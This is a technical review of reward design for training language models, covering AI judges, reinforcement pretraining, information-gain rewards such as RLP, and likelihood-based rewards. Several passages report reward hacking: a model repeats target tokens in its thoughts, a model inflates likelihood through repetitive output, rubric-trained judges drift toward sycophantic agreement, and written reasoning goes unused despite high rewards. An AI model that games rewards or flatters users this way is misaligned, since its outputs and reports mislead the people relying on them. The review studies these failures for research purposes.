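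For helpfulness and safety, Microsoft AI combines a reward model fitted only to human preferences with AI judges and programs that check explicit instructions, such as a limit of ten words (*MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). It found the programs less prone to reward hacking. The AI judges tended to encourage longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Microsoft AI penalises answers whose length falls outside the usual range for the context.

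Adding these rewards together could let a well-written but unsafe answer offset its safety penalty with a high score for quality. In one audit, the human-preference reward model gave a score of at least 3, on a scale of 1 to 5, to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft AI's safety policy. Microsoft AI therefore gives the minimum reward to any answer that its safety judge rejects. When training models to follow instructions, it lets general quality affect the update only when all the sampled answers tie on following the instructions.

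### AI feedback

Lambert says that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI. A language model scores or compares answers, usually with a written rubric, and the policy trains on those judgments. This is unsupervised only in the weak sense that nobody labels each output. People still decide which principles the judging model should apply, and earlier human data shaped that model. At Microsoft AI, the human contribution includes a safety policy and a style guide that covers even when to use emojis.

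Some methods turn human feedback into rules for an AI judge. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts yes-or-no principles from people's written comments, such as whether the code is readable, and trains a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies them. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, from Meta, first trains the judge with reinforcement learning on synthetic judgements of the policy's own answers. The synthetic judgements reduce the need for new human labels, but someone still has to choose what counts as a good judgement.

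Shapira and colleagues see explicit rules and AI oversight as a way to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But the rules can introduce their own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

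They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric for the same value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, versus 36.9% for the opposite rubrics. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. When the researchers chose values at random instead, promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubric for some values and less for others.

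## Rewarding reasoning that makes text easier to predict

A corpus-based reward depends on how well a chain of thought helps the model predict existing text, whereas rubrics and human comparisons require someone to decide what makes an answer good.

This can only work if thinking improves prediction, and before training it tends to make it worse. Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on solutions to competition problems kept out of its training. On the easiest of three sets of tokens, the model's first choice was the real next token 41.6% of the time. When it had to write a chain of thought first, accuracy fell to 3.3%. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar fall in a smaller model, from 47.5% to 10.7%. Plans don't help at first either. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) had a model plan the next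 chapter of a book and scored the plan by how much easier it made the real chapter to predict. Before training, the average improvement was −0.06%.

Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method, trained a model to write a thought at every token of a text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward is the log-probability of the next token after the thought, minus a baseline such as its log-probability without the thought. Dong and colleagues say that models tend to exploit this kind of reward by repeating the target token in the thought, and they wanted a reward that would be harder to exploit.

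### Exact matches

Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) gives a reward of 1 only if the model's prediction matches the start of the real continuation byte for byte and stops at the end of a token. For example, if the sentence "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared" is cut off after "charge", the predictions "size" and "size and" both get a reward of 1. The prediction "magnitude" gets 0, although an author could easily have written it.

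Many tokens are obvious from the context, so a small model first estimates how uncertain each one is, and training skips the easy ones. For each remaining position, the model writes eight responses, and GRPO compares their rewards. After 1,000 steps, prediction accuracy with a chain of thought rose from 3.3% to 45.1% on the easiest set and from 1.4% to 23.8% on the hardest. Most of that rise only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had when predicting directly. The net gain over direct prediction was about three to four percentage points, enough to match a model more than twice the size.

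The training also helped somewhat on other tasks. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Dong and colleagues then trained both models further on 256 questions with checkable answers. On 200 test questions, the RPT model then scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%. The RPT model was already five points ahead before this extra training, and five points is only about ten questions on this test.

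Their control for the effect of the text itself is less convincing. They trained the original model on the same maths solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, and its score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The solutions contain none of the long reasoning that the model had learned to write, so this training probably made it stop reasoning at length. The drop shows that pretraining on plain solutions can damage a reasoning model, but it is little evidence of how much RPT improves an undamaged one.

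An exact-match reward also has a problem with open-ended text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that the next token is only a proxy for good reasoning, because most passages can continue in several valid ways. Suppose "the" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and "a" follows it 40% of the time. The model gets the most reward by always guessing "the", and the reward doesn't encourage it to learn that "a" follows 40% of the time. Much of the reasoning it does learn is about the document rather than the subject. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the text is about calculating the length of a vector, but the model lists the nouns that usually follow "go over some" and considers whether a new section is starting and whether the next token begins with a space.

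### Matching the meaning of a sentence

A longer target reduces this kind of guesswork about wording and layout. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a method from Tencent in which the model predicts a whole sentence. In one version of the task, the model sees only the text before the missing sentence. In the other, it also sees the sentence after it, as when someone fills a gap in a proof. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the prediction means the same as the real text, and 0 otherwise.

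The judge at first compared the prediction with a single sentence. This was too strict, because a sentence may contain anything from one formula to the solution of a whole part of the problem. The model often predicted several sentences' worth of content at once and received no reward. Li and colleagues therefore gave the judge several sentences and had it accept any prediction that matched their beginning. Training became more stable, the model wrote longer responses and its maths scores improved. The new rule gives no extra reward for predicting further ahead, so a short, safe prediction is in principle the best choice.

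A judge adds information that the text does not contain. Its training determines which differences in wording affect the reward, and its mistakes carry over into the reward. Its task is still much narrower than that of one that rates helpfulness from a rubric. It is given the real continuation, so it only has to assess whether two passages say the same thing, not whether a step in a proof is valid. Li and colleagues also used other input from people and models. They filtered the web text with an instruction-trained model, added question-and-answer data for mathematics, and first fine-tuned the policy on examples of following instructions.

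That preliminary fine-tuning turned out to have a larger effect on the scores than RLPT did. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights:

| Test | Pretrained model | After instruction examples | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.6 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.0 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| KOR-Bench | 3.7 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
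| AIME 2024 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

A few examples of how to follow instructions cannot teach a model enough general knowledge to raise its MMLU score by 47 points. The model presumably had most of that knowledge already but could not yet give its answers in the form the test required. Low scores for purely pretrained models are therefore a poor baseline, and Li and colleagues rightly measure RLPT's gains of 3 to 8 points from the middle column. However, they did not train a comparison model on the same text by next-token prediction, so some of the gain could come from the text rather than the reward.

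The comparison with RLVR, which rewards answers checked against a key, is more informative. Starting from the same instruction-trained model, RLVR reached 27.6% and 27.7% on the two AIME competitions, barely above RLPT's 27.2% on each. RLPT followed by RLVR reached 29.9% and 29.0%. Predicting the next sentence seems to have been nearly as good a source of reward as an answer key on these problems, although the added question-and-answer data may have narrowed the difference.

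### Scoring a thought in bits

A reward of 1 or 0 discards most of what the model's probabilities reveal. RLP, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, uses the probabilities themselves. For a thought c and the real next token x, the reward is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here p is the model being trained, and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of it that predicts the same token without a thought. With base-2 logarithms, this information-gain reward is the number of bits by which the thought shortens the token's code length.

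NVIDIA's project page gives the example of a passage about how plants, algae and bacteria make their food, where the next word is "sunlight". Suppose the copy gives "sunlight" a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. Thought A is that this process runs on energy from the sun. It raises the probability to 1/2, or 1 bit, so its reward is +2 bits. Thought B is the incorrect guess that the sentence will mention water next. It lowers the probability to 1/16, or 4 bits, so its reward is −1 bit.

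The average reward is +0.5, so thought A is 1.5 above it and thought B is 1.5 below. RLP's G/(G − 1) correction doubles these differences in a group of two, which gives advantages of +3 for A and −3 for B.

With an exact-match reward, the model would often learn nothing from the same two thoughts. If it samples its guess from these probabilities, it guesses "sunlight" half the time after A and one time in 16 after B. Both guesses fail 47% of the time and both succeed 3% of the time. In either case the rewards are equal, so there is no update. In another 3% of cases only the guess after B is right, and training reinforces the worse thought. RLP compares the probabilities directly, so it ranks A above B every time.

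### The training loop

For each document in a batch, RLP goes through these steps:

1. The program picks one position at random and gives the model the text before it.
2. The model writes 16 thoughts, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. The program looks up the probability that the model gives to the real next token after each thought, and the probability that the copy gives it without one.
4. It computes the 16 rewards and, from these, the 16 advantages.
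5. It changes the weights to make each thought more or less likely according to its advantage, with a limit on the size of the change.
6. It moves the copy's weights a thousandth of the way towards the model's new weights.

The copy has less influence than this list suggests, because every thought in a group has the same baseline subtracted from its reward, and the baseline cancels out when the thoughts are compared. If the copy had given "sunlight" a probability of 1/4 in the example above, the rewards would have been +1 and −2, but the advantages would still have been +3 and −3.

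In the published formula, the slow copy never affects the update. Unless their code differs from that formula, the copy therefore cannot stabilise training or discourage reward hacking, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit it with both. It only sets the zero point of the reported reward, so that a positive number shows that thinking helped. They tested four update speeds for the copy and found average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%, but differences this small could easily be chance.

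The cancellation also means that RLP never directly compares thinking with not thinking. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts that all make the prediction worse, with rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The least harmful thought gets a positive advantage, and one update raises its probability from 25% to 29%. They argue that this is correct, since the average reward improves from −0.55 to −0.53 and better thoughts can develop from there. That is true if a useful thought exists, but where thinking can only make the prediction worse, the model can at best learn to write something that does little harm.

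### What the average reward measures

The reward for a single token is noisy, because a sensible thought can precede a surprising word. Its average has an exact meaning. Let p* be the true distribution of the next token after a given context, and let the cross-entropy CE(p*, q) be the average of −log q(x) when x comes from p*. This is the average code length of the next token under the predictor q. For any fixed thought c,

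E[r(c)] = CE(p*, p̄(· | context)) − CE(p*, p(· | context, c))

The expected reward is the average number of bits that the thought saves, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also show that averaging over all positions gives the saving per token for a whole text.

The identity depends on the model writing the thought before it sees the token, since otherwise it could copy the token into the thought. This condition also makes the saving a real compression saving. A receiver with the same model, preceding text and random seed can generate the same thought, so the sender does not have to transmit it, although generating it takes computing time.

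Unfounded confidence lowers the average reward. If two words are equally likely to come next and the copy gives each a probability of 1/2, a thought that raises one of them to 0.9 gains 0.85 bits half the time and loses 2.32 bits the other half, an average loss of about 0.74 bits. Rewards based only on the model's own confidence don't penalize unfounded confidence in this way.

The model's weights determine both which thoughts it writes and how well it predicts after reading them. A full gradient of the expected reward would include both effects, but RLP uses only the first, so prediction can improve only through better thoughts or as a side effect of changes to the weights that both share. The proof that each small update improves the average reward also leaves out the second effect, so it does not cover everything that happens in training.

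Prediction improved on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, with the average loss falling from about 2.5 to 2.2 bits per token. It is unclear whether the model wrote thoughts before the tokens in this test. If it did, the lower loss confirms that it had learned to write useful ones. Otherwise, RLP improved prediction without thoughts, which would be more surprising because RLP doesn't train that directly.

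### Results on a small model

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights, using a billion tokens from a general pretraining mix. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same text by next-token prediction. The original model and both trained copies then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples followed by RLVR. The scores are percentages.

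| | Pretrained model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths average | 24.35 | 30.77 | 31.74 |
| Science average | 34.50 | 32.01 | 39.68 |
| MMLU alone | 50.08 | 41.95 | 56.14 |
| Overall | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Overall after post-training | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |

Less than a tenth of RLP's lead over continued pretraining comes from mathematics, where the two methods scored within a point of each other. The rest comes from tests of science and general knowledge, where continued pretraining made the model worse, by eight points on MMLU. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute this to an uneven mix of subjects in the training text. RLP handled that mix much better, which is a real advantage, but the comparison makes it look better at teaching reasoning than it is.

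The overall score also gives science twice the weight of maths, because it includes one science average for the model's most likely answers and another for sampled answers. The maths average was mistakenly calculated by dividing the sum of five test scores by six. Dividing by five would give 29.2, 36.9 and 38.1, which hardly changes the gaps between the methods.

RLP's lead shrank in absolute terms after post-training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its gains "compound" with post-training. Its lead over the original model fell from 5.7 points to 3.2, and its lead over continued pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. The remaining lead is still notable because the later training taught all three models to reason.

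Both methods used the same amount of text in this comparison, but RLP used more computing because it wrote 16 long thoughts for every document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimate that RLP on 170 million tokens takes about as much computing as ordinary training on 6 billion. They therefore ran a second comparison with equal computing on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions and answers. RLP averaged 43.4% and continued pretraining 38.0% on a set of tests that left out AIME. This time RLP led by nearly six points in mathematics as well as by about five in science. This is better evidence for the method than the first comparison, though the training text consisted of reasoning problems.

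They also compared RLP with RPT on CrossThink, rewarding the same number of tokens for both. RLP scored 46.0% in mathematics and 38.8% in science, against 36.7% and 34.4% for RPT. A weak pretrained model often guesses wrong on every attempt, so an exact-match reward gives it little to learn from. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model that could already reason.

### New ability or better use of old ability

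RLP achieved these gains with few rewards. In principle it can score every token, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues scored only one per document. Their shorter runs lasted 200 steps with 512 passages per step, so they rewarded about 100,000 of 170 million tokens. A model seems unlikely to learn much science from 100,000 scores, especially since they contribute no direct gradient for the correct word.

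The choice of text also made little difference. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried six collections, and the average score rose from 34.2% to between 41.4% and 43.4%, depending on the collection. Three were sets of reasoning problems, and the others were academic papers, maths textbooks and web pages. The web pages were not entirely ordinary text, because the description of that collection mentions question-and-answer pairs. If academic papers and competition problems produce nearly the same improvement, the model is probably learning something useful for both, such as how to work through a passage before continuing it.

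An experiment with the length of thoughts supports this explanation. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues cut thoughts off at 64 tokens during training, the model's average score fell from 34.0% before RLP to 11.5%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 54% to 3%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens the average was 38.9%, and with 2,048 it was 42.2%. The 64-token limit probably trained the model to stop before finishing its work, and the model then did the same on the tests. The limit is very unlikely to have erased its knowledge of arithmetic.

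The same caution applies to the most impressive result, which came from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an NVIDIA model with 12 billion weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a version trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, applied RLP for 250 million more, and compared it with the version trained on the full 20 trillion. The overall average was 61.3% with RLP and 42.8% without. Nearly all of the gain came from science and knowledge tests, and the RLP model scored 13 points lower on AMC23, a set of competition maths problems.

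After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 68.1% overall and the comparison model 65.3%. RLP's lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, which suggests that the comparison model already contained most of the knowledge it needed and only had to learn how to produce the answers. On the science tests with sampled answers, the comparison model scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%. The gain of about three points after post-training therefore seems a fairer estimate of RLP's value than the gain before it, and it is similar for the small model and the larger one.

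RLP can also draw out ability early in pretraining. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to a version of the 12-billion-weight model that had seen only 4 trillion tokens, accuracy rose from 30% to 81% on GSM8K, but only from 11.6% to 13.1% on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Other research agrees that reinforcement learning can start early but depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved versions of a one-billion-weight model throughout its pretraining and trained each with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on checking its maths answers. For the version saved after 4 billion tokens, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed to improve. On harder problems,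 adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the benefit of reinforcement learning, but making the model four times larger did not.

The published example of a thought produced by RLP is for a news story about a competition for school classes to make Christmas ornaments, which breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model identifies the article as a description of how the contest works, predicts a detail such as what the winners receive, and includes a reminder to keep a neutral news tone. This is sensible preparation for continuing the story, but it isn't reasoning in the sense of working out something the text leaves unsaid. Much ordinary prose may contain nothing of that kind to work out.

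### Thinking without writing

The information-gain reward does not require the model to think in words. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it predicts a token, and it can stop early if further passes seem unnecessary. Tang and colleagues adapted RLP's reward to such models. Their method, LoopRPT, scores each pass k by

R(k) = log pₖ(x) − log p̄(x) − λ(k − k̄)

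where pₖ(x) is the probability of the real next token after k passes. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the baseline p̄(x), taken at pass k̄, where the copy would stop. The last term charges the model for each pass beyond that point and credits it for stopping sooner. The charge λ is smaller for tokens that the copy finds hard to predict. Because there is no written thought to sample, Tang and colleagues add random noise to the internal state to produce different attempts.

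They tested the method on Ouro, a family of looped models that make up to four passes per token. For the version with 2.6 billion weights, accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.4% to 37.2% while the average number of passes fell from 3.5 to 2.3. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. The version with 1.4 billion weights improved by less than a point on hard tokens and by 0.3 points on MMLU.

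LoopRPT extends RLP rather than replicating it, and it updates the weights differently. The reward trains the decision about when to stop. To train the internal states, Tang and colleagues differentiate the log-probability of the real token directly, as in pretraining, and give more weight to passes that earned higher rewards. The model therefore learns from both the correct token and the reward, and both could have contributed to the gains.

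## Choosing and testing a likelihood reward

RLP and several other methods reward a thought according to the probability the model assigns to a reference text after that thought. The reference text may be the answer to a question or the next paragraph of a book, for example. The methods differ in how they turn that probability into a reward, and some of these choices matter a great deal.

### Probability or log-probability

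VeriFree, a method from 2025, uses the probability itself as the reward. This is the model's chance of writing exactly the reference answer, so on average it equals the reward from sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Using the probability directly removes the luck of the draw but leaves the goal the same. Taking the logarithm changes the goal, because it changes which improvements count as large:

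| Change in probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 3.32 bits |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 bits |

Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the reward about 11 times as much as raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 if the reward is the probability itself, but less than a tenth as much if the reward is the log-probability.

Probability is the natural choice if only correct answers matter. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 produces ten more correct answers in a hundred attempts, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 produces about one more. But a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from this reward, and no model is likely to reproduce a long reference text exactly. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole text is about 10⁻³⁰. A thought that raises every token to 0.6 increases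 the log-probability of the text by 26 bits, but its probability is still practically zero.

### Totals and averages

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so longer reference texts produce rewards that are larger in magnitude. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this. All thoughts for a given prompt are scored on the same text, so the division doesn't change which one scores best. It only changes how much each prompt influences training, and that effect disappears if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation.

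A method called RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, which can change how thoughts are ranked. Suppose the answer has two tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after thought A, and 0.4 each after thought B. The average is higher after A (0.5 against 0.4), but the probability of the whole answer, which is the product, is higher after B (0.16 against 0.09). One improbable token lowers the product proportionally more than the average, so averaging penalises unusual wording less.

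That seems to help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that RLPR's average scored about 0.90 for agreement with human labels on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

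The reward can also depend on the length of the thought. In NOVER, Yang and colleagues divide the average log-probability by 1 + log |z|, where |z| is the number of tokens in the thought. The divisor is 3.3 for a thought of ten tokens and 7.9 for one of a thousand, so the same prediction scores better after a long thought than after a short one.

Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* that as thoughts get longer, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range. The rewards in a group then become almost identical, which makes training unstable. GRPO probably makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 become advantages of −1 and +1, just as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 would, so a meaningless difference changes the weights as much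 as a real one. A version of the reward that accounts for this narrowing beat the best earlier method of its kind by up to 4.0% on six of seven benchmarks.

### Which tokens to reward

A model predicts a token that is obvious from the context well after any thought, so such a token does little to distinguish good thoughts from bad ones. RPT therefore skips these tokens, while RLP picks one position at random from each document. This difference makes it harder to compare RPT's exact matches with RLP's graded score. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained with both methods on the same text and let RPT reward more tokens, RLP's average lead was 1.7 points, much less than when both methods rewarded the same number of tokens.

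A single reward for a whole thought does not show which steps helped. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds a score for each token of the reasoning. It compares the token's log-probability when the model can see the reference answer with its log-probability under a reference model that cannot. Tokens that are more likely when the answer is visible get extra credit. This could help identify the steps that lead to the answer, but it could also favour reasoning that assumes the answer and works backwards.

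The scored tokens must come from existing text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for the likelihood of its own response, as long as the response satisfied a checker. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, but the rated quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses more than tripled in length, to 1,677 tokens, and became highly repetitive. Repetition is easy to predict, so a model scored on its own text can raise the reward by repeating itself. Scoring existing text prevents this because the model cannot change the tokens being scored.

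### What to subtract

Most of these methods subtract the average reward of the other thoughts in the group. RLP also subtracts the log-probability from its slowly updated copy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain that the model would drift too far from a frozen copy. If the model learned to give "sunlight" a probability of 1/2 without thinking while the frozen copy still gave it 1/8, even a useless thought would seem to save 2 bits. They argue that a copy that followed the model without any lag would drive the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

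The worry about an up-to-date copy is less convincing. Comparing against such a copy would measure exactly what the thought adds, which should approach zero only if thoughts stop helping. The copy's score also cancels out of RLP's updates because they compare thoughts within a group, so the lag could affect training only in an algorithm without that comparison.

### An early attempt on ordinary text

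*On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Foster, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines which reward suits a model that learns to reason from pretraining text. It finds that the choice affects both what reasoning the model learns and where in the text reasoning earns a reward. The paper then introduces a reward called Reasoning Advantage, which improved a model's reasoning on free-form questions whose answers are hard to check.

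General text proved harder. Foster and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning on it, so the model learned from a fixed collection of thoughts and could not try new ones as it improved. Their analysis suggested that this method was too weak to search the enormous space of possible thoughts, and they recommended more powerful algorithms, perhaps online ones. A year later, RPT and RLP both sampled new thoughts throughout training. Their gains are consistent with this explanation, although they also differ from the earlier work in other ways.

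### Meta's comparison

*Checking the Checkers* points out that the same method gets different scores from different graders, so results from separate papers are a poor guide to which reward is best. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the main rewards under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain about 7,000 and 39,000 maths problems with short answers. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 theorems with proofs, and Alpaca contains about as many everyday requests, mostly with long answers.

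The rewards were exact match, probability, average token probability, log-probability, average log-probability and JEPO. JEPO takes the logarithm of the average probability over a group of thoughts. If two thoughts give the answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, their log-probabilities average −5.5 bits, but the logarithm of their average probability is −2 bits. One good thought is therefore enough for a good group score. Each thought's advantage is how much the group score changes when that thought is left out.

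Kwiatkowski and colleagues also fine-tuned each model to give the reference answer directly, without a thought. These are the percentages of short answers that the models got right when they always chose the most likely token, after training with 32 thoughts per problem:

| | Starting model | Exact match | Probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
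| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 11.5 |

Every reward worked, but fine-tuning without thoughts failed because these models cannot solve such problems in one step. The differences between the rewards are mostly too small to mean much, especially with only two runs of each. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the likelihood rewards beat exact match at this group size, but log-probability scored slightly below exact match for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four thoughts per problem, exact match beat log-probability in three of the four comparisons.

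The differences were larger when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. Sampling lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points after log-probability training but barely changed it after exact-match training. On DeepScaleR, the Qwen model's sampled answers were right 38.6% of the time after exact-match training and 25.8% of the time after log-probability training.

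Code length shows the opposite pattern. Exact-match training raised Qwen's average code length for the correct DeepScaleR answers from 3.7 to 5.1 bits per token, even as it nearly tripled the model's accuracy. Log-probability training reduced it to 0.85 bits. The expected exact-match reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or zero, so it does nothing to discourage confident mistakes. The log-probability reward penalises them heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability for every plausible answer, and sampling then sometimes picks a wrong one. Shortening the code and raising accuracy are evidently different goals, even when the encoded text contains only correct answers.

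### Thoughts that disappear

On proofs and everyday requests, no program could check the answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the reference texts. The probability reward failed on the proofs, as expected with such long texts. Log-probability improved prediction on both datasets, but the thoughts almost vanished:

| | Bits per token at the start | Bits per token after training | Thought length at the start | Thought length after training |
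|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 1.9 | 1.6 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 1.7 | 1.5 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, requests | 1.9 | 1.4 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, requests | 2.0 | 1.3 | 84 | 17 |

The lengths are in tokens and include about five for formatting, so Qwen wrote almost nothing before its proofs. Fine-tuning without thoughts gave the same code lengths to within 0.003 bits per token. The log-probability reward in this study also trains the model directly on the reference text, so once Qwen stopped writing thoughts, only ordinary fine-tuning remained.

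The collapse probably started because thinking made prediction worse at first. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems and found that longer thoughts on the same problem tended to go with lower log-probabilities. Training compares thoughts on the same problem, so it favoured short ones. Thoughts also became shorter early in log-probability training on the maths problems, but they grew longer again once reasoning began to help.

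Preserving the length of the thoughts did not improve prediction. A stronger KL penalty kept them from shrinking, as did a penalty for each token short of a minimum length, but both made prediction worse. In another experiment, the researchers first trained Llama to write proofs with its own thoughts in context. The thoughts then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but prediction was still no better than with fine-tuning alone. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO did eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers in the earlier paper, after about ten times as much training with larger batches.

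They are unsure why thoughts help with short answers and not with long ones. It may be harder to learn which parts of a long thought are useful, but then the minimum length should have helped. The model may also have time to reason internally while it processes a long answer, but not a short one. The scoring may be another reason, because the model predicts each token of the proof from all the earlier tokens of the real proof, and by the second line these contain better reasoning than its own thought. If so, a thought should help most with the start of a passage, and methods that score only a token or a sentence should be less affected.

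Log-probability is the most widely usable of these rewards, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude. On long answers, however, it was safe mainly because training with it became ordinary fine-tuning, and it did not teach the models to reason about proofs.

### Many valid continuations

In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast ordinary text, which has many valid continuations, with maths problems, which have definite answers. They also object that matching the one continuation in the corpus does not rigorously check the logic. Their method learns from maths problems with known answers.

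Exact matching has a serious problem when several continuations are valid. In the earlier example, where "the" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "a" 40%, a model that guesses each word as often as it occurs earns an average reward of 0.52, while one that always guesses "the" earns 0.6. VeriFree's probability reward gives the same averages, so it also favours always guessing "the".

A log-probability reward favours a model that gives realistic probabilities to both continuations. If the text continues with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 2.67 bits. The real text only has to be among the continuations to which the model gives high probability, not the most probable one. Yang and colleagues make the same point about NOVER's perplexity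 reward for stories.

The target is still noisy, because a good thought can score lower than a worse one when the actual continuation is unusual. Much of the effect of arbitrary wording cancels when training compares thoughts on the same passage, since no thought could have predicted that wording. The effect does not cancel when a thought happens to contain the author's phrases, and such a thought can score higher than a sounder one in different words. *Checking the Checkers* notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that adding equivalent reference answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

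Tan and colleagues are also right that the reward does not measure whether the reasoning is valid. If a textbook proof contains an error, the thought that best helps the model predict the next line is one that anticipates the error.

### Useful to the model, but not necessarily to a reader

A likelihood reward depends on whether a thought helps the model predict the text, so the thought does not have to be true or even intelligible. If the next sentence is about photosynthesis and ends in "sunlight", the false claim that plants eat light might improve the prediction as much as a correct explanation, and so might the single word "sun".

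Related evidence comes from rewards that check answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of the models' reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and calculated how far the probability of its answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A value of zero means the reasoning made no difference. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone.

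For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, training reduced causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the written reasoning seems to have done little to improve the answers.

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward while ignoring the thought it wrote. A likelihood reward depends on how the thought affects prediction. If no thought in a group has any effect, all the rewards are equal and training reinforces none of them. Likelihood training should therefore favour thoughts that the model uses, although Meta's results show that it can also remove thoughts altogether when their effect is harmful.

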